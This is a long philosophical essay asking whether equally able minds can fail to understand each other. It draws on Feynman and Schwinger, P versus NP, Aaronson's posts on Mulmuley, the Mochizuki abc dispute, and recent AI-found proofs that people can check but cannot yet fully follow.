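# Can minds of comparable capability be mutually unintelligible?

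## What it means for a mind to be unintelligible

Two minds are mutually unintelligible when neither can follow the other's reasoning. A difference in ability explains why a toddler cannot follow a tax lawyer. It is harder to say whether minds of about the same ability can fail to understand each other, how long the failure could last, and what would cause it. Philosophers have mostly approached the question through language and translation, and computer scientists through the resources needed to solve problems. The question applies to people as much as to any aliens or machines that might one day match them.

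A good human case comes from physics. In the spring of 1948, Richard Feynman and Julian Schwinger each presented his own version of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrically charged matter interact, at a conference in Pocono Manor, Pennsylvania. Schwinger calculated with operators, algebraic symbols for the creation and destruction of particles, while Feynman drew pictures of particles moving through space and time, sometimes backwards in time. Afterwards the two met in the hallway and compared answers. Schwinger would explain a term as the creation and then the annihilation of a photon, Feynman would draw what he guessed was the same thing, and the terms matched. "He didn't understand my pictures and I didn't understand his operators," Feynman recalled in a speech that Schweber (1986) reprints in *Feynman's visualization of space-time processes*. For one correction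 to the energy levels of hydrogen, Feynman's answer was 1,000 megacycles and Schwinger's was 1,050.

Feynman told this story thirty years later, and it is good enough to call for some caution, but a letter from the time supports it. In September 1948 the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had spent weeks with both men, told his parents that Feynman and Schwinger spoke "such completely different languages" that neither could properly understand what the other was doing. The historian Kaiser quotes the letter in *Dyson on Feynman and Schwinger*. By then Dyson had proved the two theories mathematically equivalent, after seeing how to do it on a long bus ride across the country. Recalling the ride much later for Web of Stories, a filmed archive, he said that Feynman "was essentially talking the same language as Schwinger". Dyson had found a way to translate between the two languages, which had not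 themselves changed.

### Five things called understanding

Understanding another mind can mean at least five things: predicting what it will do, translating its words, checking its conclusions, grasping its reasons, or knowing what it is like to be it. This section is about grasping reasons. Someone who grasps another mind's reasons can restate its reasoning, draw new consequences from it and say where it would fail. At the Pocono conference, Feynman and Schwinger could check each other's results but had at best a vague sense of each other's reasons.

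We can sometimes predict what someone will do without understanding why. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wondered whether, after some experience, we might foresee a person's reactions and still be unable to follow him. *God, Lions, and Englishwomen* (Schroeder, 2018) illustrates this with a Monty Python sketch in which a bed salesman puts a bag over his head whenever anyone says "mattress", and takes it off when his colleagues stand in a tea chest and sing "Jerusalem". A customer could soon predict this behaviour perfectly and still not understand it. We can also understand choices we would not have predicted. A club chess player who reads a champion's notes may see exactly why each move was strong, but would not have guessed any of them.

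Understanding people is also separable from being able to translate their language. Wittgenstein remarked that a traveller can master the language of a strange country and still find its people a complete enigma. We can also sometimes understand people's reasons without knowing their language. Anyone who sees a family dragging its boats up the beach under a black sky can tell that they are protecting the boats from a storm, even without understanding what they are shouting.

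The gap between checking a result and understanding it has recently become obvious. Suppose a chess program prints a forced win in twelve moves. A patient player can confirm that every defence loses and still not know why the first move was worth considering, or whether the plan would work if one pawn stood a square further back. Mathematics now has a much larger example. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), released the next day, certifies the proof as correct after several independently written checkers accepted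 it. Yet Alpöge conceded in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026). McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Some philosophers would not call such a thing a proof. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. That dispute is about what mathematicians should value. Whichever side is right, people know that the theorem is true but do not yet know why. The opposite is common. A newspaper reader can understand why astronomers infer a planet from the regular dimming of a star without being able to check their measurements.

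Another kind of understanding is knowing what it is like to be another creature. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, used the example of bats, which perceive their surroundings by echolocation. A person can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic, but this tells him only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel thought the same problem could arise between people: the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth was inaccessible to him, and presumably his was to that person. But he also wrote that a Martian without sight could understand lightning as a physical event, and that intelligent bats or Martians might learn more about the human brain than humans ever will. So two minds could be unable to know what each other's experience is like and still follow each other's arguments. Shared experience also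 guarantees little about understanding another's reasoning, since two people with toothache can know what the other is feeling without being any better able to follow the other's algebra.

### What makes two minds equals

Two minds have comparable capability when they have similar success on a wide range of problems, using similar time and memory, whatever methods they use. A single test score is poor evidence of comparable capability. Two students who each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly may share only 60 correct answers. One may have finished in forty minutes and the other in three hours. One may know the formulas by heart while the other derives them each time, and a third student with the same score may have seen half the questions before.

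The condition about time and memory rules out some of these differences. A mind that needs a hundred times as long to match another is not its equal in the relevant sense, and neither is a chess program that plays as well as a grandmaster but can do nothing else. Equals can still differ in knowledge, method, senses and aims. If they fail to understand each other, one or more of these differences must be the cause, since by hypothesis neither lacks ability.

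Computer scientists define time and memory precisely using the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that sits over one square at a time, a fixed number of states, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the rules use the current state and the symbol under the head to determine what the head writes, which way it moves, and what the next state is. For example, to add one to a number written in tally marks, the head moves right past the marks to the first blank square, writes another mark, and stops. Time is the number of steps the machine takes, and memory is the number of squares it uses. Turing also showed that a single machine can imitate any other, step by step, if its tape contains a description of that other machine. This property is called universality. A person with enough paper and patience could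 also imitate any Turing machine, so some thinkers expect that any general reasoner could eventually understand any other.

### Which way the failure runs, and how long it lasts

Often only one of two minds fails to understand the other. Schroeder mentions that a child cannot make sense of what people do at the stock exchange because their reasons are too complicated. The traders have no such trouble understanding the child. Differences in ability typically produce this one-way pattern. Two minds are mutually unintelligible only if neither understands the other, and equal ability does not ensure this, because one may have studied the other. By the end of the summer of 1948, for example, Dyson could follow both Feynman and Schwinger, although they could not follow each other.

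Failures of understanding also differ in what it would take to end them. A failure is temporary if ordinary study would end it, persistent if only an impractical amount of effort would, and permanent if no effort would. The failure of 1948 was temporary. Dyson sent off his paper in October, and Schweber records that a dispute at a physics meeting in January 1949 finally drove Feynman to learn the operator formalism, which then helped him write up his own theory. Kaiser adds that Dyson had shown the theories to be mathematically but by no means conceptually equivalent, so a physicist who could convert one into the other might still think very differently in each. Better tools can make a persistent failure temporary, but they cannot end a permanent one. While a failure lasts, it is much harder to tell whether it is persistent or permanent, because even a century of failed attempts is consistent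 with both.

The P versus NP problem is a famous open question about impractical amounts of labour. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* introduces it with the task of choosing 100 of 400 students for a dormitory, given a dean's list of pairs who may not both get a place. Checking a proposed hundred is easy, since it contains only 4,950 pairs to compare with the list. Finding an acceptable hundred by trial is hopeless, because there are about 10^96 ways to choose, more than the number of atoms in the known universe. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions it can check that fast. The question is whether the two classes are the same, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

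Nobody knows whether these problems can be solved by fast methods, though most experts think they can't. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that tens of thousands of them are equivalent, so a fast method for one would yield a fast method for all. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", but that prediction is riskier than it used to be. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related algebraic conjecture in November 2026. Researchers had regarded that conjecture since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the original.

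The dormitory example shows how one reasoner could give another an answer that the recipient can check in a morning but could not have found in a lifetime. A list of a hundred compatible students is hard to find, but once someone has found it, there is nothing left in it to understand. Using P versus NP to show that minds of comparable capability can be unintelligible to each other would therefore take a further argument that reasons, and not only answers, can be this hard to find.

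The claim that equals can be mutually unintelligible can mean three things. The weakest version is that they can fail to understand each other for a while, and the case of Feynman and Schwinger leaves no doubt about that. A much stronger version is that two equals might need an impractical amount of effort to understand each other, and the strongest is that no amount of effort would ever be enough. Evidence for the weakest version does little to support the other two. If anything, it counts slightly against them, because we know about these cases largely because someone like Dyson helped each side understand the other.

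### A foreign language, a cipher and a lion

Two strangers with no common language can't translate each other's speech, though they may well be equally capable. This barrier is temporary. They start with pointing and gesture, and within a few months they can usually hold a conversation. A dead language that survives only in a few short inscriptions may never be deciphered, but that is because too much evidence has been lost, not because its writers' minds were unintelligible. Whether a living language could resist every attempt at translation is a separate question, and the philosopher Donald Davidson denied that the idea even makes sense.

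Encryption also blocks translation, even if the sender thinks exactly as the reader does. A reader who has the key understands the message at once, but recovering it without the key is hard. How hard depends on the state of mathematics, because much modern encryption relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha says in Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) that if P turned out to equal NP, almost all of this encryption would become breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice, since the method might be too slow to use. Even then, a cipher would remain unbreakable if its key were truly random, as long as the message, and never reused, because the intercepted text would fit every possible message of that length equally well. This is permanent failure in the strictest sense, but it has nothing to do with how anybody's mind works, so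 an argument that some mind is permanently unintelligible has to show more than that a key is missing.

Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk we wouldn't be able to understand it," and readers disagree about what he meant. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock takes him to mean that we could never learn a language of growls and roars, because the lion's way of life is too alien. Schroeder objects that Wittgenstein elsewhere refused to call noises a language if we could not learn to understand them, and that the surrounding remarks concern people whose language we have already mastered. On Schroeder's reading, we would understand the lion's words. For example, a male lion that takes over a pride may kill his predecessor's cubs. If he told us in plain English that he was about to do so, we would know what he was thinking but find him as strange as before.

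On that reading, the lion example shows that translation is not enough for understanding, but not that the failure is permanent. A lion is also hardly our equal at most intellectual tasks. Wittgenstein did give an example involving equals. In a note of July 1948, he wrote that someone may feel he will never understand certain people, such as Englishwomen as Europeans see them. Schroeder suggests that such cases partly reflect a lack of shared taste, since a man who finds a joke childish cannot play along with it, and to that extent does not understand the person who laughs. This is a real sense of "understand", but it demands more than grasping reasons. Someone who can explain why the joke works on its audience, invent another that would work as well, and say which audience would not laugh has understood the reasoning behind it, even if he never laughs himself.

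## Aaronson's "Truth vs. Higher Truth" and the argument drawn from it

In January 2009 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, published a short blog post titled *The T vs. HT (Truth vs. Higher Truth) problem*. He quoted a passage on P versus NP by Freeman Dyson, who had translated between Feynman and Schwinger, and then described his own first meeting with a colleague, Ketan Mulmuley. He took no position on whether minds can be unintelligible to each other, but someone else later turned the post into an argument about minds.

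In 2011 the blogger Alexander Kruel, who wrote under the name XiXiDu, asked what it would mean for a superhuman machine to be incomprehensible to people, and whether any machine could be. He drew on this post and an earlier one of Aaronson's, and concluded that beings fundamentally on the same level might still fail to comprehend each other. If so, a mind that baffles us may be our equal with different knowledge or more time, and we should not assume that it belongs to a higher order.

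Kruel did not lay out the argument step by step. Aaronson's two posts contain material for at least three versions of it, based on a missing vocabulary, a colleague who is hard to follow, and a difference in speed.

### Dyson's passage

In the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, Dyson called P versus NP the central mystery of computability. He explained it as the conjecture that we can solve some problems quickly in individual cases, but not with any quick algorithm that works in all cases. His example was the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. He wrote that all the experts took this problem to be "P but not NP". He added that nobody could even have formulated the mystery of P versus NP within the nineteenth-century mathematical universe of the German mathematician Hermann Weyl.

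Aaronson said the passage contained "several howlers" and left his readers to find them, then gave in and listed them. Dyson had swapped P and NP. Every problem in P is also in NP, so nothing can be in P but not NP. His phrase about solving individual cases is correct only if it means that we can quickly check a proposed solution. When readers defended the phrase, Aaronson replied that problems in much larger classes also have easy individual cases, so the phrase isn't specific to P versus NP. He also noted that the question is not about computability, though he wasn't sure whether that counted as a howler.

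Another reader caught a subtler mistake. The salesman problem belongs to NP only if we ask whether some route is shorter than a given limit, because then a route under the limit proves that the answer is yes. Proving that a route is the shortest is much harder. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, 855,597 units long, that Keld Helsgaun found on 18 March 2003. Anyone with the data could check its length. Researchers needed another fourteen months, and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, to prove that no shorter trip existed.

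Despite all this, Aaronson thought Dyson "absolutely right" at a deeper, poetic level, because people had lacked the language even to express P versus NP until very recently. Aaronson's readers had little trouble with the errors. One asked whether the swapped letters were just a typo. They knew the subject well enough to work out what Dyson must have meant, which is some evidence that able people can understand each other even when the wording is quite bad.

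### Teaching P versus NP to Arthur Cayley

Dyson's remark about the nineteenth century suggests an argument with three premises. Mathematicians of that time lacked the concepts to state P versus NP. The best of them were as able as the best today. Nobody can follow reasoning about a question they cannot state. If all three are true, equally able minds can fail to understand each other.

I doubt anyone would dispute the premise about ability. The strength of the other two premises depends on how much vocabulary was missing, which we can estimate by planning the lessons needed to teach it.

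 Suppose that a complexity theorist, someone who studies how much time and memory problems require, could visit Arthur Cayley in Cambridge in 1880. Cayley was one of the leading algebraists of the century. He would have to learn roughly the following, in this order:

1. A problem, in the technical sense, is an endless family of yes-or-no questions. Cayley would recognise single members of such families. In 1857 William Rowan Hamilton had invented a puzzle about finding a round trip through all twenty corners of a dodecahedron. The general problem asks the same about any network at all.
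2. We can write each question as a string of symbols, and the length of the string, n, measures the question's size.
3. An algorithm is a mathematical object with an exact definition. Cayley used algorithms all the time, and Charles Babbage had designed a programmable machine in the 1830s. But Cayley had no definition that would let him prove something about every possible method, including methods that nobody had thought of yet. Turing's machine provides one.
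4. The cost of an algorithm is the number of steps it takes in the worst case, and what matters is how this number grows with n. If n is 100, an algorithm that takes n^2 steps needs 10,000 of them. One that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, which would keep a computer busy for 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. With this, Cayley could define P.
5. A yes answer may have a certificate, a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check quickly. With this, he could define NP as well.
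6. We can sometimes translate one problem into another, so that a fast method for the second gives a fast method for the first. In 1971 Stephen Cook used such translations to identify the hardest problems in NP, the ones that stand or fall together.

After the fifth lesson Cayley could have stated the question, and after the sixth he could have seen why people care about it. Undergraduates cover all six lessons in a few weeks of lectures, and Cayley would probably have needed only days.

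Cayley would also have found some of it familiar. Gabriel Lamé had counted the steps of an algorithm in 1844, when he proved that Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers never takes more divisions than five times the number of digits in the smaller one. By 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons had noticed that some answers are much easier to check than to find. He asked which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799, and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. The answer is 89,681 and 96,079, which anyone can check with a pencil in a few minutes. The biggest gap in Cayley's vocabulary was the third item on the list.

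Once mathematicians had a definition of an algorithm, they could discuss P versus NP without the modern terms. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) describes a letter the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. Gödel pointed out that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n^2 steps, mathematicians could leave their mental work on yes-or-no questions entirely to machines. This is very nearly P versus NP, stated fifteen years before Cook's paper in words von Neumann already knew. Weyl, who had died a few months earlier and had been a colleague of both men in Princeton for many years, could surely have followed the letter too.

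Dyson and Aaronson were right that people once lacked the language for P versus NP, but that is not enough to support the argument about minds, because someone who cannot state a question today may be able to state it next week. Mathematicians took decades to discover these concepts, but a student can learn them quickly, and only the learning time matters to whether one mind can understand another.

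The argument is stronger if there is no teacher. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who proposed it, said in AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he would have much preferred a human discoverer "who could explain their thought process". He said that people who solve a problem also share the thinking that led to the solution, and that this thinking is often more valuable than the solution. If Cayley had found a modern paper on P versus NP with nobody to explain it, he might have needed years to reconstruct the definitions, but he would have had a good chance of succeeding because a proof contains many clues to what its terms mean.

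Two people can each fail to understand the other because they lack each other's vocabulary. Cayley wrote about invariants, quantities that stay the same when we change the variables in an algebraic expression, using symbolic methods that few computer scientists could now read. Before any lessons, he and his visitor might each have found the other's work unintelligible. But the lessons would fix this in both directions, so the example supports only the weakest version of the claim, that equals can fail to understand each other for a while. To support the claim that the failure could outlast any practical effort, someone would need to find a chain of concepts too long for an able student to get through in a lifetime, whereas the chain for P versus NP has five or six links.

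### Could anyone follow Mulmuley?

Aaronson's description of Mulmuley seems to avoid the problem of missing history, since the two men were contemporaries in the same field. They met when Aaronson visited the University of Chicago, and Mulmuley told him about a geometric approach to P versus NP. Mulmuley would move between several distant areas of mathematics in a single sentence while the listener struggled to follow. Aaronson wrote that Mulmuley's ideas seemed to remain "in limbo between incoherence and profundity", while making just enough sense to keep people listening.

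The argument drawn from this meeting is that Mulmuley and Aaronson were of similar ability, Aaronson could not follow Mulmuley's reasoning, and so a mind can fail to understand its equal. The first premise is plausible, though nobody measured their ability. The second is only partly true. Aaronson contrasted Mulmuley with the people who emailed him supposed proofs every few months. He wrote that they were hunting polar bears in the Sahara, because they ignored known results about why the problem is hard, such as theorems that rule out whole families of proofs. Mulmuley, he wrote, might have had strange equipment for hunting polar bears, but "he's in the Arctic all right". To say this, Aaronson must have understood something of how Mulmuley's approach dealt with those obstacles.

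Nothing in the post suggests that Mulmuley had trouble following Aaronson. Aaronson's trouble following Mulmuley also came from a first meeting, which is weak evidence about what further study would achieve. Readers' comments under the post give a mixed picture. One reader had tried to read about Mulmuley's work and could not understand it. Another understood at least the outline of the plan, because they asked whether it was really aimed at a related algebraic question, VP versus VNP, and how one would get from there to P versus NP.

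Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had begun the programme, geometric complexity theory, in 2001. It starts from two formulas that look almost the same. For a square table of numbers with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables work similarly, but with many more products. A table with 13 rows and 13 columns already gives more than six billion, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. There are shortcuts for computing the determinant, but nobody had found one for the permanent.

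VP and VNP are the algebraic counterparts of P and NP. Roughly, VP contains the families of formulas that we can compute with few additions and multiplications, and VNP includes both VP and the permanent. *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (2025) describes the permanent as complete for VNP, which means a fast way to compute it would give a fast way to compute everything else in VNP. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that there is no fast way to compute the permanent.

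One approach to proving this is to ask how large a determinant must be to equal a given permanent. For a permanent with two rows, a determinant with two rows is enough, because replacing b by −b makes the determinant ad + bc, which is the permanent of the original table. For a permanent with three rows, changing signs no longer works, and we need a determinant with seven rows. The question is how fast the determinant has to grow as the permanent gets larger. If it has to grow faster than any fixed power of the permanent's size, then there is no efficient way to write permanents as determinants.

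Mulmuley and Sohoni translated this into geometry. We can treat the coefficients of a formula as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. Replacing the variables of a determinant of some size with weighted sums of those variables, in every possible way, gives a set of points. These points, together with the points they approach, form a shape. The permanent gives a shape in the same way, after we multiply it by extra factors so that the two formulas have the same degree. If the determinant can express the permanent, the permanent's shape must lie inside the determinant's.

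They hoped to use symmetries to prove that it does not lie inside. Representation theory, the algebra of symmetry, breaks the functions on each shape into basic components. If one shape lies inside another, every component that occurs for the inner shape must occur for the outer one. A single component that occurs for the permanent but not for the determinant, called an occurrence obstruction, would therefore prove that this determinant is too small.

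In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that this plan cannot work. Their paper *No occurrence obstructions in geometric complexity theory* shows that no such component exists once the determinant's size is at least the 25th power of the permanent's. The test therefore cannot show that the determinant's size has to grow faster than every fixed power of the permanent's. Their proof does not rule out a finer test, which compares how many times each component occurs.

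Bürgisser, Ikenmeyer and Panova had to restate Mulmuley and Sohoni's reasoning, derive new consequences from it and find a place where it fails. They could hardly have done that with ideas that only Mulmuley could follow, and for the argument about minds, this matters more than whether he was right. Their proof appeared seven years after Aaronson's post and took the ordinary effort of specialists in a difficult subject.

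Much of the difficulty of Mulmuley's programme again came from missing vocabulary rather than from his way of thinking, because many computer scientists have never studied algebraic geometry or representation theory. Cayley helped to found invariant theory, on which the programme draws, and might have found parts of the programme easier than Aaronson did.

### The programme's target falls

AI systems have since answered the question about permanents and determinants without using Mulmuley's programme. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Valiant's conjecture, the warm-up to P versus NP, in November 2026. According to Aaronson, Anthropic's result implies that a determinant able to express a permanent of size n must have a size of at least e raised to a constant times (log n)^(4/3). This eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, because n^k equals e raised to k times log n, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually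 outgrows any constant multiple of log n. The only exception is arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent equals the determinant because plus and minus are the same.

Mulmuley's programme targeted this question, but Aaronson notes that the new papers take a more direct route. As far as he could tell at first, both compress the computation in some ingenious way and then use diagonalization, a technique for building an object that differs from every item on a list. Georg Cantor made it famous in 1891, so Cayley could have learned it in his lifetime.

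P versus NP itself remains open. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent when the exponential time hypothesis fell, then raised it to 96 after the new proofs. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". Varun Kanade, a researcher at Oxford, is more cautious. He thinks the problem still needs new mathematical methods, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

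Nobody yet knows whether Mulmuley's ideas will contribute to the answer, but other people did learn to follow them. His case therefore supports the claim that an expert can baffle a peer for a time, though it doesn't show that the bafflement was mutual. Aaronson now expects that it might take years to understand the solutions that AI systems have found to dozens of open problems. If so, those solutions will be a harder test than the ideas of Mulmuley, who enthusiastically explained his work to anyone nearby.

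### A difference in speed

The other post Kruel used, Aaronson's *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), responds to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that by about 2045 people would upload their brains to computers and live forever. Aaronson guessed that human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away, which now looks wrong. But he also rejected, for reasons that don't depend on his timeline, the idea that future AIs would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs. He argued from the universality of computers that we could still understand a mind that thought ten thousand times as fast as ours, though only by replaying its history in "extreme slow motion".

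To turn this into an argument for unintelligible equals, we have to count the fast mind and the slow one as being on the same level because they can eventually grasp the same things. The slow mind cannot keep up with the fast one, so two minds on the same level can fail to understand each other.

The problem is that "same level" is ambiguous. If it means that two minds could grasp the same things given unlimited time, the conclusion may be true, but it concerns minds that differ enormously in what they can do in a year. If it means comparable capability, including similar speed, the example does not fit, because one mind is ten thousand times faster. The fast mind would also have no trouble following the slow one, so only the slow mind would fail to understand the other.

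A difference in speed could cause a lasting failure of understanding if replaying the faster mind's reasoning would take longer than the slower mind has. This is the only one of these arguments that shows more than a temporary failure, but it drops the assumption that the two minds are equally capable. Aaronson's own point was almost the opposite, since he was explaining why even a vastly faster mind would remain comprehensible in principle.

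Kruel claimed only that differences in knowledge, education, culture or luck could make people of similar potential seem to be on different levels, and he accepted that ordinary humans could catch up with enough time. To show that equals can remain unintelligible to each other, we would need a case in which both sides had years to study and every chance to ask questions, and still could not follow each other. The dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about how addition and multiplication interact, comes much closer to that than the conversation in Chicago does.

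## Human peers who fail to understand each other

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. Most specialists still do not accept the proof, and Mochizuki says they have misunderstood it. Lack of ability on either side does not explain the disagreement. Mochizuki took his doctorate at Princeton at 23 and made his name in anabelian geometry, which studies how much of a geometric object we can recover from a group of its symmetries. His best-known critic, Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn, won a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, at 30.

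### The abc conjecture

The conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let d be the product of all the different primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime used only once. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so d is 210, ten times as large as c. Usually d is larger than c, but 3 + 125 = 128 is an exception. Because 125 is 5 × 5 × 5 and 128 is a product of seven 2s, the only primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30, less than a quarter of c. Such exceptions require high powers of small primes, and the conjecture is that they are very rare.

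The exact statement, given in O'Neil's *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012), is that for any ε greater than 0, only finitely many sums have c greater than d^(1+ε). The ε is necessary because infinitely many sums have c greater than d, including 1 + 8 = 9, 1 + 80 = 81, 1 + 728 = 729 and so on through the powers of 9. Raising d to a slightly higher power makes the test stricter. For example, 128 exceeds 30^1.4 (about 117) but not 30^1.5 (about 164). The most extreme known sum is 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343, where 6,436,341 is 3^10 × 109 and 6,436,343 is 23^5. Here d is only 15,042, and c is about d^1.63.

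A proof would settle many other questions. One example involves the equation x^n + y^n = z^n, which Fermat's Last Theorem rules out for n above 2. Suppose it had a solution in which x, y and z have no common factor. The primes that divide x^n, y^n and z^n are the same ones that divide x, y and z, so d is at most xyz, which is less than z^3. If n is 6 or more, z^n is greater than d^2, and the conjecture with ε = 1 allows only finitely many such sums.

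### From the four papers to the meeting in Kyoto

Mochizuki spent nearly twenty years building inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) alone, according to Asahi Shimbun's *間違い見つけたら1.4億円 「未来からやって来た数学理論」の正体*. The four papers on the theory run to more than 700 pages and define even their basic concepts from scratch, according to NHK's *数学「ABC予想」新たな証明理論の研究発展させる論文に賞創設* (2023). Asahi Shimbun reports that mathematicians dread the theory because they cannot even tell which part they do not understand. Mochizuki's colleague Akio Tamagawa compared it to an intricate machine that tires the brain.

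Three months after the papers appeared, O'Neil wrote that anyone who claims a proof must convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to work it out for themselves. Some still tried. In 2015 a group of arithmetic geometers, most of them new to the theory, met in Oxford to study it and present Mochizuki's earlier papers to each other. The number theorist Kiran Kedlaya recalls in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that the workshop was enlightening but brought no breakthrough.

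In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix, a specialist in anabelian geometry at Frankfurt, spent most of a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Afterwards Scholze and Stix wrote that the proof broke down at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, and that small changes would not fix it. Mochizuki answered that their simplifications had turned his theory into a different one.

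### Corollary 3.12

The corollary is an inequality that, if true, implies the abc conjecture, according to nLab, an online mathematics encyclopedia. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) gives a simplified version that makes the idea easier to see.

Raising numbers to a power preserves multiplication but not addition. The square of 2 × 3 is 4 × 9, but the square of 2 + 3 is 25, not 4 + 9. Two separate copies of the whole numbers can be linked by matching each number in the first copy with its Nth power in the second. If N is 2, the 3 in the first copy corresponds to the 9 in the second. This links the multiplication in the two copies but not the addition. The height of a number is its logarithm, so going from the first copy to the second multiplies heights by N.

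Mochizuki claims that an algorithm can use what the copies share, namely multiplication and certain groups of symmetries, to rebuild enough of the addition in both at once, with only a small error. We could then compare the two heights on a single scale. If one height is h, the other is N × h, yet the two agree up to an error E. So N × h is at most h + E, which means h is at most E divided by N − 1. In the full theory, h is the height of an elliptic curve, a curve that mathematicians can construct from the sum a + b = c, and a limit on h limits how far c can exceed d.

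Mochizuki himself says that the rebuilding looks hopeless for ordinary whole numbers. The dispute is about whether the heavier machinery of the full theory achieves it. Scholze and Stix argued that the separate copies contribute nothing to the proof, and that if we treat them as the same and track the scales carefully, we need a correction about as large as the quantity we are trying to limit. In the simplified version, E would grow to (N − 1) × h, and the inequality would reduce to the statement that h is at most h. Mochizuki replies that his argument depends on keeping the copies apart. In *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* (2021), he calls critics of this kind the "redundant copies school".

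Neither side has changed its position. In 2020 Mochizuki's institute announced that its own journal, of which he was chief editor, would publish the papers. Scholze told *Nature* that his judgment had not changed in any way, according to *Latest on abc*, a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit. A reader's comment on another of Woit's posts, *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, quotes Scholze's 2020 verdict that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work". The journal published the papers in 2021, after seven and a half years of review. Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, devotes about fifteen pages to what he calls mathematical misunderstandings. Other number theorists still treat the conjecture as open. *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes*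 (2026), for instance, takes it as an unproved assumption.

### A year and a half of explanation

A few days in 2018 may have been too short. Fumiharu Kato, a mathematician who had written a popular book about IUT, began preparing a longer attempt in 2023. His team, Project LANA, started full work in September 2024 and kept its existence secret until March 2026. One of its aims is to translate the theory into Lean, a program that checks proofs. Kedlaya joined, and so did Hoshi, who had sat beside Mochizuki in 2018. Two other members, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, had led the translation into Lean of a difficult theorem by Scholze. Scholze had set that task as a public challenge in December 2020, partly because he was not completely sure of his proof, and their team finished it in July 2022.

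Hoshi's job was to explain the theory to the members, and at meetings in Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States he took them through it, especially the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. In March 2026 he admitted that many of them still felt there was "some insurmountable wall" at that step. Topaz said that they had repeatedly reached the same point from several directions, and could now state it precisely enough for Lean but could not get past it. Translating the whole of Scholze's theorem, a much smaller job, had taken about as long.

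The team released an interim report in July 2026. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the original papers do not clearly explain why two calculations of a certain volume are "tautologically equivalent", or why one of an algorithm's several possible outputs should be the same as data that the input already determines. The team is still suspending judgment and has ruled out neither a gap in the proof nor a lack of understanding among its own members.

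The interim report also examines Scholze and Stix's 2018 objection, in passages a reader quotes in the comments under Woit's *Various and Sundry* (2026). The team agrees that the comparison Scholze and Stix described cannot work, and that repairing it would leave an inequality too weak to prove the abc conjecture. But the team does not think Mochizuki intended this comparison. They understand his version to depend on a different condition, which is "not manifestly false" but which they cannot prove. Kedlaya also thinks the apparent inconsistency of 2018 came from a miscommunication. Woit, who describes his view as a non-expert's, sees no real change. He thinks Scholze and Stix pointed to exactly the right place in the proof, and that Mochizuki has never given a convincing argument for it.

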